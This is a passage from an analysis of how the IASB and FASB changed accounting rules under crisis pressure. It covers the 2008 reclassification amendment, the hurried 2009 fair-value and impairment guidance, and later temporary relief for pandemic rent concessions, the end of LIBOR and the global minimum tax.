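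The researchers also found that bid-ask spreads widened for banks that had transferred assets, mostly for those that did not provide all the required disclosures. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when traders fear that others know more than they do. The board had let banks use hindsight on the understanding that they would disclose it in the notes to their accounts. But the IASB cannot enforce its own standards, and where national enforcement was lax, some banks used the relief without giving investors the full explanation.

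In later years, the banks that had used the option had less capital under stress tests, lower credit ratings and a slower recovery in their share prices, especially if they had received no government support. The study makes no causal claim. Weaker banks were more likely to transfer assets and would probably have done worse anyway.

Almost no bank used the option in 2009 or afterwards. Bischof and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of backdating, because from 1 November a bank had to commit before it knew what prices would do. The market recovery from spring 2009 may also have contributed, since banks had less to gain from avoiding fair value when prices were rising. Still, banks largely lost interest once they could no longer see the outcome, which suggests that hindsight was much of the option's appeal.

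Bischof and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of the transfers. Paananen and colleagues (2012) found that a bank's decision to transfer assets was associated with its capital ratio and the size of its securities portfolio, and that the reported values of transferred assets were less closely linked to share prices than those of assets still at fair value. Lim and colleagues (2013) found that analysts' forecasts were less accurate for banks that had transferred assets. Neither result proves that the transfers made banks harder to understand, since banks whose assets were already hard to understand had most reason to transfer them. But both fit the evidence on spreads, and suggest that figures in the notes did not fully replace figures in the main accounts.

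### Would a carve-out have been worse?

On 11 November 2008, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned Tweedie, whose critics had called the board spineless. The transcript, *Banking Crisis* (2008), records arguments from both sides.

Investors were the main critics. The CFA Institute (2008), a professional association for investment analysts and fund managers, argued that rushed changes made under pressure from minority interests would damage the quality of financial reporting. In its poll of members in the EU, 79% opposed suspending fair value and 85% thought a suspension would reduce confidence in banks. The poll is only indirect evidence about the amendment, which relaxed fair value for some assets but did not suspend it. Charles Cronin of the CFA Institute told the committee that the board had caved in, though he thought it a pragmatic choice. Murrall read out a fund manager's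 view that investors would not regain confidence until banks had fully written down their bad assets.

Banks were more positive. Russell Picot, speaking for the British Bankers' Association, said the amendment had brought the rules closer to the American ones and spared banks unnecessary write-downs, but he too wanted any future fast procedure to include consultation.

Tweedie argued that the alternative was worse. He described "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away" and said the board knew which words the Commission planned to delete. The Commission could delete words but not add them, so it could remove the ban on transfers but could not set a price for them or require disclosure. Banks might then have moved assets back to their original purchase price. In the example above, a bank that had paid 100 for bond A could have shown it at 100 when it was worth 70, without readers knowing.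 Tweedie also feared that another European carve-out would end US interest in adopting international standards. The board had at least asked the FASB, the SEC and the major accounting firms whether its version matched the US rules.

He admitted that the board had made a mistake on the transition rule and added, "That is what happens when you do not consult." He told the committee that the episode had damaged the board and that, on a recent visit to the United States, people had asked him whether it was a European body. He had considered resigning. He also thought the American rule was no better than the IASB's, and told The Accountant that ideally the Americans would have changed theirs. But the FASB could not make controversial changes while Congress was dealing with a rescue bill that might open the way to suspending fair value.

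The harm the carve-out would have done is uncertain. McCreevy's speech asked only for the flexibility that American banks had, and IAS Plus' *Commissioner McCreevy urges easing accounting rules for banks* (2008) noted that his text did not support press reports of transfers at original cost. But his intentions mattered less than his powers, and deleting parts of a standard was a crude way to change it. Accountancy Age's *Pleas to stop fair value carve-out for Europe* reported that later that October the Commission was still considering suspending two paragraphs of IAS 39, which would have let banks take even derivatives out of fair value. This supports Tweedie's account of what a carve-out could do, and shows that the amendment had not ended the pressure.

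On 27 October, the Commission sent the IASB three further requests to be settled in time for year-end accounts. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that they concerned transfers of assets that banks had chosen to carry at fair value, the treatment of certain complex credit securities, and impairment of available-for-sale assets. This time the board organised public meetings with the FASB in London, the United States and Tokyo, and the two boards agreed to follow due process on anything that came out of them. Tweedie told Accountancy Age (*Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change*) that the board would not let anyone pressure it into rushing again.

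European ministers pressed the board again in June 2009, after the FASB had relaxed its own rules. The Accountant reported that Tweedie told them the board would stick to its plan for replacing IAS 39 in stages, and that they accepted this. No carve-out followed. The episode shows that a firm timetable could satisfy governments when it was short enough. It does not prove that the board could have refused in 2008, because by 2009 markets were calmer and the board could offer ministers new rules in time for that year's accounts.

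The choice in October 2008 was therefore reasonable if the Commission was days from acting, and Tweedie had good grounds to think it was. He also hoped to protect the prospect of US companies adopting the IASB's standards, but they still report under the FASB's. Although the board called the amendment short-term relief, it set no expiry date, and the option to transfer assets remained in IAS 39 until IFRS 9 replaced that standard in 2018.

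### The emergency clause of 2010

When the trustees suspended due process in Beijing, the constitution contained no emergency procedure. The February 2009 version, reproduced in the IASC Foundation's *Annotated Constitution showing proposed changes* (2010), allowed 75% of the trustees to approve departures from the constitution, but only minor ones made for practical reasons, and skipping consultation on a disputed rule was not minor.

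The trustees began a review of the constitution at the same Beijing meeting and in December 2008 asked for views on a faster procedure, among other things. They received 68 letters. Most people who commented on a faster procedure accepted that a crisis might require one, but stressed that any acceleration should be "extremely limited", according to the IASC Foundation's *Part 2 of the Constitution Review* (2009). The trustees proposed a procedure in September 2009 and approved the final changes in January 2010, which took effect on 1 March (IFRS Foundation, 2021).

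Under the emergency clause, the board may set a comment period of under 30 days only in exceptional circumstances and only if 75% of the trustees agree beforehand. The trustees may not let the board drop the comment period altogether. With 22 trustees, 17 must agree, so six can block a request.

The ban on skipping consultation would have changed what happened in 2008. The board would have had to publish a draft and wait at least a few days for replies, as it had considered doing, and someone would probably have found the fault in the transition rule. The vote alone would have made no difference, because the trustees in Beijing were unanimous. A consultation of a few days would favour banks and audit firms, which have specialists ready to answer, over investors. The clause sets no minimum length, so 17 trustees could approve a consultation of a single day.

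The clause also governs only how the board consults. Stephen Haddrill of the Association of British Insurers had suggested to the parliamentary committee planning for extreme conditions in advance, including which rules could be relaxed, so that markets would know what to expect. The argument over content would then take place at a calmer time, when no bank knew which assets it would want to move. The trustees adopted a procedure for emergencies but no such plan, and they did not require an emergency rule to expire or to go through a full consultation later.

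The trustees also could not bind the Commission. When MPs asked Tweedie whether he had any assurance that the threat would not recur, he said he had not asked for one and did not think he would get one. In a similar crisis, the board could hold a short consultation under the clause, but the Commission could still delete the disputed paragraph before the consultation closed.

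## Consultation cut to fifteen days: the FASB in spring 2009

Five months after the IASB skipped consultation, the FASB came under similar pressure and shortened its consultation instead. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee got the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to promise new guidance within three weeks. The board published two proposals on 17 March, took comments until 1 April, voted on 2 April and issued the final texts on 9 April. One covered how to value assets that had almost stopped trading. The other allowed companies to exclude part of the loss on an impaired bond from reported profit.

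### Guidance that nobody dared to use

By September 2008, companies were asking how to apply Statement 157, the fair value standard, to assets with no working market. Staff of the SEC and the FASB answered in a joint press release on 30 September. Three days later the FASB proposed a staff position, a short document that the board must approve and that can amend a standard. *Levitt, Beresford on Congress, FASB and Fair Value* (2009), published by FEI, an association of finance executives, reports that the board took comments for six days and approved the text on 10 October. The staff position took effect immediately, including for third-quarter accounts that companies had not yet published.

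In the text, which Herz later attached to his testimony, the board told companies not to treat every sale in a disrupted market as forced, or to accept every recorded price as fair value. Where no relevant prices existed, companies could forecast the asset's cash flows and discount them at a rate that allowed for the risks a buyer would want payment for. FEI (2008) reported that some commenters were unhappy that the board had not defined an inactive market, but that the board kept to a list of indicators.

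Companies made little use of this freedom. Denny Beresford, a former FASB chairman, told FEI that the board had worded the guidance too generally. Companies feared that their auditors or the SEC would challenge their estimates, and the auditors feared the same from the PCAOB. Many companies kept using the last recorded price.

The bank rescue law of 3 October 2008 had given the SEC 90 days to study fair value accounting. The SEC's *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards* (2008) summarises the resulting report, in which the staff advised Congress not to suspend fair value. They recommended better guidance on inactive markets and a reassessment of the impairment rules. On 18 February 2009 the FASB announced a project on the inactive markets guidance, which it expected to finish by the end of June. It had no comparable deadline for impairment,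 which it was considering with the IASB as part of a wider reform.

### A promise before a draft

Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the hearing on 12 March, opened it by saying that Congress would have to act if the standard-setters did not. His main example was the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta, one of the regional institutions that lend to American banks (House Financial Services Committee, *Mark-to-Market Accounting*, 2009). The bank expected to lose $44,000 on three mortgage securities, starting in about 15 years, but the impairment rules required it to report a loss of $87.3 million because the securities' market price had collapsed.

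Kanjorski also argued for speed because taxpayers paid for any delay, since the government now often supplied the capital when a write-down left a bank short. Herz offered to publish draft guidance in early April, followed by a short comment period. Kanjorski replied that one of three pending bills would become law before then. Another member, Gary Ackerman, asked whether the board could finish everything in three weeks. Herz said that he would have to talk to his colleagues, but when Ackerman pressed him, he agreed that the board could and would. He pointed out only afterwards, in reply to another member, that he had one of the board's five votes.

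James Kroeker, the SEC's acting chief accountant, made the same commitment and added that his staff would help the Commission if the FASB did not act. The SEC could write accounting rules itself, so the board faced possible replacement as well as possible legislation, and it had a deadline before it had written a draft.

### Valuing an asset that hardly trades

The FASB's final text on valuation, *Determining Fair Value When the Volume and Level of Activity* (2009), lists eight signs that trading has fallen sharply, such as few recent sales, out-of-date quotations and a wide gap between buying and selling prices. A company that finds such a fall must examine observed prices more closely and may need to adjust them. It then judges whether each sale was orderly. Evidence that a sale was not orderly includes a seller close to bankruptcy, too little time to market the asset, or a price far from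 those of other sales.

The company gives a forced sale little or no weight. It must take an orderly sale into account, and must also consider a sale it cannot classify, but with less weight than an orderly one. It may not argue that its plan to keep the asset makes the price irrelevant, since fair value depends on what buyers would pay, not on the owner's intentions.

The board included an example of a mortgage security that had barely traded for nine months. The owner estimates the yearly return a buyer would demand. It starts with 3% on government debt, adds the 2.5 points of extra return that the security offered when it was issued and a 7-point rise since then, and subtracts half a point for differences between the security and the index it used, which gives 12%. Two brokers' quotes imply 15% to 17%, but they do not come from actual sales and the owner cannot check the brokers' models.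 The owner settles on 13%.

Small differences in this rate can change the security's value substantially. If the security promises a single payment of 100 in five years, its value is 100 / (1 + rate)^5, which is 54.3 at 13% and 45.6 at 17%. The owner's choice therefore gives a value 19% higher than the lower of the two quotes. Companies had to disclose their methods and inputs every quarter, but the owner in the board's example discloses the effect of other possible rates voluntarily.

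### Splitting a loss in two

The other text, the FASB's *Recognition and Presentation of Other-Than-Temporary Impairments* (2009), covers debt securities that a company does not hold for trading. Under the old rule, when the price of such a security fell below its amortised cost, the company could keep the fall out of profit only by stating that it intended and was able to hold the security until the price recovered. Otherwise the whole fall usually reduced profit.

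Under the new rule, the whole fall in a security's value reduces profit only if the company intends to sell the security, or will more likely than not have to sell it before the price recovers. If neither applies but the company does not expect to recover its cost, it splits the loss. The credit part, which reduces profit, is the amortised cost minus the present value of the cash the company still expects to collect, discounted at the security's original rate of return. The rest goes into other comprehensive income, which holds gains and losses that change equity without passing through profit.

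The bank from the earlier example has equity and regulatory capital of 80 before any loss and a required minimum of 60. It paid 100 for a bond, now classified as available for sale, that promises 121 in two years, a return of 10% a year. The bank now expects to collect only 108.9. Discounted at 10% a year for two years, that is worth 90, so the credit loss is 10. But buyers now want a return of about 25% a year and would pay only 70, so the total loss is 30. The other 20 comes from the higher return buyers want.

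| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bond in the accounts | 70 | 70 |
| Loss in reported profit | 30 | 10 |
| Loss recorded outside profit | 0 | 20 |
| Equity | 50 | 50 |
| Regulatory capital | 50 | 70 |

Regulatory capital differs because US supervisors disregarded losses on debt securities that banks recorded outside profit. The bank's capital goes from 10 below its minimum to 10 above it, although the bond is worth the same and the bank expects the same cash. The income statement must still show the full loss of 30, then subtract the 20 recorded outside profit.

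The rule also applied to losses that banks had already recorded. If a bank had written off the full 30, still held the bond and did not expect to sell it, it moved the 20 out of its accumulated losses when it first applied the rule. This immediately raised its regulatory capital. The bank did not restate its earlier accounts.

The board approved the valuation guidance unanimously, but the split by only 3–2. Thomas Linsmeier and Marc Siegel dissented because they believed investors preferred to see the full loss in profit. They wrote that if bank supervisors needed the two parts separately, companies could show both within profit and supervisors could decide which to count. Linsmeier complained in Treasury & Risk's *Fair Value Twist* (2009) that the board kept taking on this responsibility instead of leaving it to the regulators.

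The dissenters also doubted that anyone could separate the parts reliably, since buyers were demanding a higher return partly because they were unsure whether borrowers would pay. In the example, the credit loss would double to 20 if the bank expected to collect 96.8 instead of 108.9. The charge to profit now depended on the bank's own forecast, at a time when nobody could forecast mortgage defaults with confidence. The Atlanta case has the same weakness, because the $44,000 was the bank's own estimate.

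Linsmeier and Siegel expected that the easier test for avoiding a full write-down would reduce reported losses. They pointed to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and to Japan in the 1990s, where delay in recognising losses had made matters worse. They also warned that if one board changed its rules alone, both would face pressure to adopt whichever rules looked most lenient.

### What 600 letters changed

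The two proposals and a third on quarterly disclosure drew more than 600 letters. The board revised the texts in several ways. *Board Approves Three FASB Staff Positions*, a note by Sarno, Reese and colleagues for clients of the audit firm Deloitte, described the changes on the day of the vote.

| Subject | Proposal of 17 March | Final text of 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in an inactive market | Distressed unless shown otherwise | Company weighs the evidence on each sale |
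| Valuation guidance applies to | Financial assets | All assets and liabilities at fair value |
| Splitting of losses applies to | Debt and equity securities | Debt securities only |
| Compulsory from | First quarter of 2009 | Second quarter, with the first optional |

The first revision was the most important. Suppose a security sells once, at 50, and a bank's model values it at 75. Under the proposal, the bank could have ignored the sale unless it had evidence that the seller had acted freely, which an outsider rarely has. The final text requires the bank to take the sale price into account unless the evidence suggests a forced sale. An accounting standards committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had opposed the proposal, fearing that companies would stop estimating a selling price at all. The committee's chairman welcomed the clarification, according to the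 Journal of Accountancy's *FASB Approves New Mark-to-Market Guidance* (2009).

The board also required companies that applied one of the two texts early to apply the other, and it expanded the disclosures. FEI's *FASB Votes To Issue Final Guidance On Fair Value, OTTI, Disclosures* (2009) reported that Russell Golden, then the FASB's technical director, planned to review early users from the start of May so that the board could correct problems before the rules became compulsory. The texts had no expiry date.

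Fifteen days were therefore enough for outsiders to find a serious flaw and for the board to remove it. In October 2008 the IASB had learned of its drafting fault only after publishing. But the letters did not persuade the FASB to drop the splitting of losses, which the CFA Institute, the Consumer Federation of America and the FASB's own investor advisory committee had criticised. Kanjorski had also suggested this split at the hearing, although the SEC's staff had already written in December that such a split could help investors.

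### Profits, share prices and the case for relief

Some large institutions gained immediately. Wells Fargo said the change had added $4.4 billion to its capital in the first quarter, Citigroup said it had added $413 million to its earnings, and the Federal Home Loan Bank of Boston said it had added $349 million to its earnings. *Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule* (Pulliam and McGinty, Wall Street Journal, June 2009) collected these figures and quoted an analyst, Robert Willens, who expected bank earnings to rise by 7% on average in the second quarter. The companies' figures do not separate the effect of the valuation guidance from that of the split, and a few large gains are weak evidence about the typical bank.

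Share prices are weaker evidence. The Dow Jones index briefly passed 8,000 on the day of the vote, for the first time in two months, and the Washington Times (2009) attributed this partly to the FASB. But the leaders of the G20 countries announced their response to the crisis the same day. Even if the rule did raise share prices, investors may have thought banks were less likely to breach their capital minimums, not that the accounts were more accurate.

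Whether banks needed the relief depends on how much damage fair-value accounting had done. The SEC's staff concluded that it did not appear to have played a meaningful part in the bank failures of 2008, which they attributed to growing credit losses, doubts about asset quality and, in some cases, lost confidence among lenders and investors. As described earlier, the later research that Bischof, Laux and Leuz summarised supports the same conclusion.

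A study of failures provides less evidence about banks that survived but cut their lending or sold assets to protect their capital. Kevin Bailey, of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told the House Financial Services Committee that capital rules already ignored most temporary price changes, except on assets held for trading. But an impairment did reduce regulatory capital, because the write-down to fair value reduced profit. The link critics of fair value worried about was therefore real but narrow, and the FASB's split addressed it directly.

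Supervisors could have broken that link themselves. When Barney Frank, the full committee's chairman, asked whether regulators had discretion over how such losses affected capital, Bailey said yes. William Isaac, a former head of the agency that insures US bank deposits, thought using that discretion would achieve little, because investors, depositors and short sellers react to the published accounts. But many investors were then watching tangible common equity, roughly shareholders' equity without goodwill and other intangible assets, and the FASB's change barely affected it. In the example, equity is 50 under either rule. Isaac's argument therefore supports the change only to the extent that people were reacting to reported profit.

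### Did keeping to the minimum protect the board?

After the vote, Theresa Polley, president of the foundation that oversees the FASB, said that its trustees had discussed the plan by telephone on 16 March and agreed that the board was acting within the established minimum comment period. Herz added that the board had followed full due process and had probably received more input than in a normal three-month consultation. He told FEI that it had approached forty investors in financial institutions and that most of them supported the split.

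The fifteen-day minimum was about a sixth of the three months with which Herz compared it. The trustees gave their view four days after Herz had promised Congress a date, and the board voted one day after the comment period ended. Staff could read letters as they arrived, but those that came at the deadline were unlikely to change anyone's mind. Herz's forty investors are evidence that investors disagreed, but the board chose whom to approach, and the organised groups that wrote in were mostly critical.

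Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, called the proposals "a rush job" and said that the board had given up some of its independence to protect it. FEI answered that Congress had mainly brought forward work the FASB had already agreed to do, and that the board could draw on the October letters and several public meetings. This is a good defence of the valuation guidance, which arrived about three months early, but a weaker defence of the split, which the board took out of a longer joint project and passed by one vote.

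The proposal would have failed if Lawrence Smith, who voted with the majority, had changed his mind. He said that the critical letters had made him think long and hard, and he asked how the board could "ignore what is going on around us", but in the end he judged the split an improvement.

The political pressure was well organised. Pulliam and McGinty found that 31 financial firms and trade groups spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter and gave $286,000 to members of the committee. The lobbying total includes spending on other issues, so it overstates what they spent lobbying on accounting.

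On 28 April, three members of a FASB advisory group, including former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, threatened to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Chittum's *More on the Journal’s Banking-Lobby Story*. The Financial Crisis Advisory Group, set up by the FASB and the IASB, later urged politicians to stay out of accounting rule-making, American Banker reported in *Congress To Quit Meddling In Accounting Rules*.

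The board still controlled the wording, which it used to reject the proposal's most generous feature, but it lost control of when it acted and, on impairment, of what it worked on first. A minimum comment period cannot prevent that loss of control, because the period starts only after the board has decided to act.

### The IASB declines to follow

The pressure on the IASB that the dissenters had warned about came before the FASB published their warning. EU finance ministers (Ecofin), meeting in Prague on 3 and 4 April, called on the IASB to work with the FASB to address the issues immediately and achieve equivalent treatment. They warned that differences between the two sets of rules could distort competition.

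The IASB had already asked for views on the American proposals on 20 March and allowed 30 days, twice as long as the FASB had. According to the IASB staff paper *Summary of views received on FASB staff position No. FAS 157-4* (2009), respondents thought 30 days appropriate, and several criticised the FASB's speed. Few respondents liked the presumption that sales in an inactive market were distressed.

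The IASB replied on 24 April that the American valuation guidance was consistent with a report its expert panel had published in October 2008, so banks under both sets of standards were already working to the same principles. On impairment, the IASB (2009) called an immediate response "unnecessary". None of the 67 comments it received supported all the changes needed to match the American rule, and its advisers mostly urged it not to make piecemeal changes. It promised to publish proposals within six months for replacing IAS 39.

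Copying the rule would also have been harder than the ministers' statement implied. International standards had no concept of an "other-than-temporary" impairment, and they let companies reverse some write-downs when conditions improved, which the American rules did not. To match the FASB fully, the IASB would have had to stop European banks from making those reversals. European banks also needed the change less, because the October 2008 amendment had already let them move many bonds to amortised cost.

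Tweedie could therefore refuse the ministers' request and still offer them something by the end of the year. When they pressed him again in June, he gave four reasons for not simply adopting the American impairment rule, according to Hamilton (2009). The IASB followed its ordinary procedure for the valuation guidance. It decided to include the guidance, largely in the FASB's words, in an exposure draft on fair value due in May, so that the public would have the usual time to comment.

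## Temporary relief and postponed dates

Both boards can also act quickly in a less contested way, by making a narrow amendment after a short consultation. These amendments often apply only for a limited time. The boards can instead leave a rule unchanged and postpone the date when companies must start using it.

### When the IASB may shorten its consultation

Under the current Handbook of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB may cut its usual 120-day comment period to as little as 30 days if a matter is both narrow and urgent. The trustees' oversight committee must approve the shorter period by a simple majority.

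A narrow change affects few contracts and interacts with few other rules, so readers can absorb it in weeks and a mistake does limited damage. Urgency matters because a short comment period makes it harder for small organisations and investors to reply, so the board should use one only if waiting would do more harm. The committee's approval means the board does not decide alone whether a change is urgent, and the committee has less reason to favour a quick result because it does not decide the accounting. For a comment period shorter than 30 days, the board needs the trustees' vote under the emergency clause of 2010.

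The Handbook does not require a hurried amendment to expire. The boards have chosen to set expiry dates for some of these amendments but not for others.

### Rent in the pandemic

In spring 2020 many landlords cut or postponed rent, sometimes because governments required it. IFRS 16, the IASB's leases standard, requires a tenant to record its future rent as a debt and its right to use the property as an asset. When the payments change, the tenant must work out whether the contract already provided for the change, for instance in a clause on events beyond either side's control. If it did not, the change is a "lease modification" and the tenant must recalculate the debt at a new interest rate. *IFRS 16 Leases and covid-19* (2020), an IFRS Foundation staff paper for the oversight committee, explained that this work would be unduly onerous for a large number of leases, though not for one. Many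 companies were also preparing their first annual accounts under IFRS 16.

The staff proposed letting tenants skip deciding whether a rent concession was a lease modification and account for it as if it were not one. This also changes reported profit. Suppose a shop pays rent of 10 a month, has 30 months left on its lease and gets three months free, saving it 30. Leaving interest aside, a shop that treats the waiver as a modification reduces its lease asset by 30, which lowers its costs by 1 in each of the 30 months. A shop that uses the relief reports the whole gain of 30 at once. Two shops with identical leases could therefore report quite different profits for 2020, so investors had good reason to want the relief to be short.

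The staff thought even a 30-day comment period was too long, because companies with a March year-end needed the change by the end of May. They asked for 14 days, citing the urgency, the narrow scope, the limited life of the relief and its small expected effect on the information investors received. They added that 14 days would still give investors time to dispute how small that effect would be. The trustees agreed on 17 April, according to IAS Plus' *IASB publishes proposed amendment regarding COVID-19-related rent concessions* (2020), and the board published its draft on 24 April. It received 96 letters by the 8 May deadline and issued the amendment on 28 May, less than six weeks after the trustees' decision.

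The relief was optional and covered only tenants. The board left landlords out because it thought their accounting was less complicated. Tenants could use the relief only for rent concessions that were a direct consequence of the pandemic. The new payments also had to total about the same as the old ones or less, no other term of the lease could change substantially, and the concession could reduce only payments originally due by a set date. The draft limited the relief to payments due in 2020. In response to letters received during a two-week comment period, the board moved the date to 30 June 2021, which helped companies, and required tenants to disclose the effect on profit, which helped investors (IASB, 2020).

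IFRS Foundation's *Covid-19-Related Rent Concessions beyond 30 June 2021* (2021) explains that the board set the date because, without it, a tenant could have attributed many later rent changes to the pandemic. The board also expected a date to be easy to apply. But if a landlord waived the rent for June and July 2021, the whole concession fell outside the relief, including the June part.

By early 2021 landlords were negotiating concessions that ran past June, and companies' representatives asked the IASB for more time. Some wanted only six more months. The staff proposed a year, to reduce the risk of having to extend again, according to IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases and covid-19* (2021). The trustees approved another 14-day consultation, from 11 to 25 February, which drew 50 letters. The board issued the extension on 31 March, moving the date to 30 June 2022.

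Nick Anderson and Zachary Gast voted against the extension. They objected that investors had supported the relief in 2020 because it was limited to a specific period, which the board was now lengthening by 12 months. They also pointed out that companies were no longer applying IFRS 16 for the first time, which had been a main reason for the relief. But the IASB staff paper *Feedback and project redeliberations* (2021) reports that all ten investors and analysts the staff consulted during the comment period supported an extension, since nobody had expected the pandemic to be so severe for so long. All ten also wanted the board to keep a time limit, and most opposed going beyond June 2022.

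Some companies asked the IASB to let tenants that had rejected the relief in 2020 adopt it now. The IASB refused, and it required tenants that had used the relief to keep using it for similar leases. In October 2008 it had let banks pick individual assets after seeing more than three months of prices. The rule for tenants left much less room for choosing with hindsight, though a tenant making its first choice could still wait until it knew how much rent it had saved.

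The IASB's speed did not always help companies in the EU. EFRAG, the European Commission's advisory group, held a fast-track consultation and gave its advice on 2 June 2020, but the endorsement did not appear in the Official Journal until 12 October, according to EFRAG's *IFRS 16 and covid-19*. By then, four and a half months of the relief's original 13-month window had passed. Some respondents told the IASB that companies had reluctantly gone without the relief because they could not be sure it would be endorsed in time for their accounts.

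### The end of LIBOR

LIBOR was a set of daily interest rates meant to show what banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used them to set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. After a scandal over manipulation, British regulators announced in 2017 that the rates would end. Contracts that referred to LIBOR then needed a replacement rate.

This created an accounting problem because changing the interest rate in a contract can count as ending it and starting another. Suppose a company borrows at LIBOR plus 2% and signs a second contract, a swap, under which it receives LIBOR and pays a fixed 3%. Its interest cost is 5% whatever LIBOR does. Hedge accounting keeps changes in the swap's value out of profit as long as the two contracts match. If the company replaced LIBOR in both contracts, it would still pay about 5%, but under the ordinary rules it might have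 had to stop hedge accounting and report those changes in profit.

The FASB proposed relief on 5 September 2019 and took comments until 7 October. The guidance came out in March 2020 and let companies treat such changes as continuations of the old contracts. It was due to expire on 31 December 2022. According to Deloitte's *Don’t Let the Sun Go Down on Thee* (2022), the board chose that date because the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had announced that it would not compel banks to support LIBOR after the end of 2021. That left a year for contracts that were slow to change.

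ISDA (2019), the trade association for the derivatives market, had objected to any fixed date. It argued that other countries were replacing their rates on different timetables, and that some rates might end after the FASB's relief did. It proposed that the relief either end for each contract when that contract moved to a replacement rate, or continue until the board withdrew it with at least two years' notice. ISDA's members stood to gain from longer relief, but its warning about timing proved correct in March 2021, when the British regulator announced that the main dollar rates would continue until 30 June 2023, six months after the FASB's relief was due to lapse.

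The FASB took 21 months from that announcement to move its own date. It published a proposal on 20 April 2022, with comments due by 6 June. The proposal would also have let companies hedge a wider range of rates based on SOFR, the main American replacement for LIBOR, but the board dropped that change in October. The final text came out on 21 December 2022, ten days before the relief would have expired, and moved the date to 31 December 2024. *FASB Issues Two-Year Extension on Accounting Rules that Facilitate Shift from LIBOR* (Lugo, 2022) reports the board as saying that a significant number of contracts could not have used the relief under the old date.

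The IASB responded to the LIBOR reform in two phases. For the second, it published a draft on 9 April 2020 and allowed 45 days for comment because the matter was urgent (EY, 2020). It issued the final rules that August without an expiry date. The relief covers only contract changes that result directly from the reform and leave the contract economically equivalent, so it no longer matters once a contract has left LIBOR. This approach is close to what ISDA had suggested to the FASB, and the IASB never had to extend the relief.

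Such an ending works when there is an observable event for each contract, but the pandemic had no comparable event. A few respondents in 2021 suggested that the rent relief should last until COVID-19 was no longer classified as a global pandemic. The World Health Organization did not end its emergency declaration until May 2023, ten months after the date the board chose, and most investors had opposed extending the relief by even six months. When an ending depends on another body's announcement, that body determines how long the relief lasts without considering the effect on accounts.

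### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits that large multinational companies earn in each country. The agreement made it harder to work out deferred tax, the tax a company records now because it expects to pay it later. Suppose a company has a factory in a country that taxes profits at 10%, and the company has already deducted 100 more for tax than in its accounts. It will pay tax on that 100 in later years, so it records a deferred tax of 10. The minimum tax could add another 5, but only if the company's overall rate in that country is still below 15% in those years, which depends on its future profits there.

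IAS 12, the IASB's income tax standard, requires companies to calculate deferred tax under enacted laws. The question therefore became urgent as soon as one country legislated, and South Korea did so on 31 December 2022, according to EY (2023).

The IASB published a draft amendment in January 2023 that would forbid companies to record deferred tax arising from the new tax rules. It allowed 60 days for comment, half the usual time, and IAS Plus (2023) noted that the oversight committee had agreed to the shorter period because the matter was urgent. The board approved the amendment at a special meeting and issued it on 23 May. Companies could use the exception immediately, but they had to tell investors about their likely exposure to the tax before it took effect.

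The IASB called the exception temporary but set no end date, because it wanted to see how countries would apply the tax before deciding what should replace the exception. That is a fair reason, but without an end date the exception will continue unless the board acts. Few people have much reason to press for its removal, since the exception spares companies a difficult calculation, and removing it would give investors only an estimate that depends on many forecasts.

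### When the FASB's staff answered instead

The FASB dealt with both rent and the minimum tax without amending a standard or asking for comments. Its staff answered the rent question at a public meeting on 8 April 2020 and published a question-and-answer document two days later, seven weeks before the IASB's amendment. The document lets companies account for a pandemic concession as though the original lease had provided for it (FASB 2020, reproduced by PwC).

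The American relief went further than the IASB's, covering landlords as well as tenants and setting no end date. Where a landlord postponed rent without reducing it, the staff expected companies to account for the change in different ways and did not prefer any one method. Companies got help quickly, but investors, who had supported the IASB's relief on the condition that it was temporary, had no formal chance to ask for a time limit.

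The American and international rules on rent concessions were substantially the same before the FASB's staff issued its answer, according to an IFRS Foundation staff paper from April 2020. The FASB's staff called this answer an interpretation, reasoning that the leases standard had not contemplated so many concessions agreed so quickly in a crisis. The IASB's staff thought the relief created an exception and therefore required an amendment. The IASB staff's view seems more natural, since the American answer lets a company assume rights that its contract may not contain.

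The case for a staff answer was stronger on the minimum tax, because the FASB's staff were applying an existing rule to a new tax that resembled an old one. On 1 February 2023 they said that the new tax was an "alternative minimum tax", and under US rules companies already did not record deferred tax for taxes of that kind. Deloitte pointed out that the United States had had such a tax for companies before 2018. The board took no decision of its own. American companies had their answer five weeks before the IASB's consultation closed, and the outcome was essentially the same.

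### Moving the date instead of the rule

Postponing a standard gives companies more time to prepare without changing its content. This helps when they lack the staff or systems to apply a sound rule, but not when the rule itself produces bad results. Meanwhile, investors keep getting the old information, and companies that prepared on time have spent money earlier than they needed to.

During the pandemic, the FASB postponed standards as well as issuing its staff answer on rent. Its leases standard already applied to listed companies but not yet to private companies and nonprofits, and Accounting Today reported that the board was preparing to give them another year. The board then postponed both the leases and the revenue standards for certain organisations (KPMG, 2020). Auditing standard-setters have also postponed rules, and the EU has postponed duties under its AI Act.

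The most disputed postponement of 2020 came from Congress and concerned a standard on credit losses that the FASB had issued in June 2016. Large listed banks had to apply it from January 2020. The standard requires a bank to record all the losses it expects over the life of its loans as soon as it makes them, whereas the old rules had it record a loss only once the loss was probable. A bank that lends 1,000 and expects to lose 20 records 20 at once. If a pandemic raises the expected loss to 50, the bank records another 30 that quarter, even if no borrower has missed a payment.

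Congress passed the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law, on 27 March 2020, four days before the end of the first quarter in which the large banks were using the standard. Section 4014 allowed banks to put off applying the new rules until the national emergency ended or 31 December 2020, whichever came first. The FASB had not proposed this and did not consult on it. The SEC's staff said they would not object if banks using the option described their accounts as complying with American accounting standards. Two banks with identical loans could therefore report different losses and both claim to comply with the same standards.

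The federal banking agencies announced a measure on the same day. A bank that applied the standard could keep most of its effect out of regulatory capital for two years and then phase it in over three. Supervisors thus separated the capital figures from the accounts directly, as critics of the 2009 changes had said they could. The four largest American banks applied the standard in 2020, while some smaller ones delayed. The agencies' measure gave banks much less reason to want the accounting delay, and investors in the banks that applied the standard still got the earlier warning of losses.

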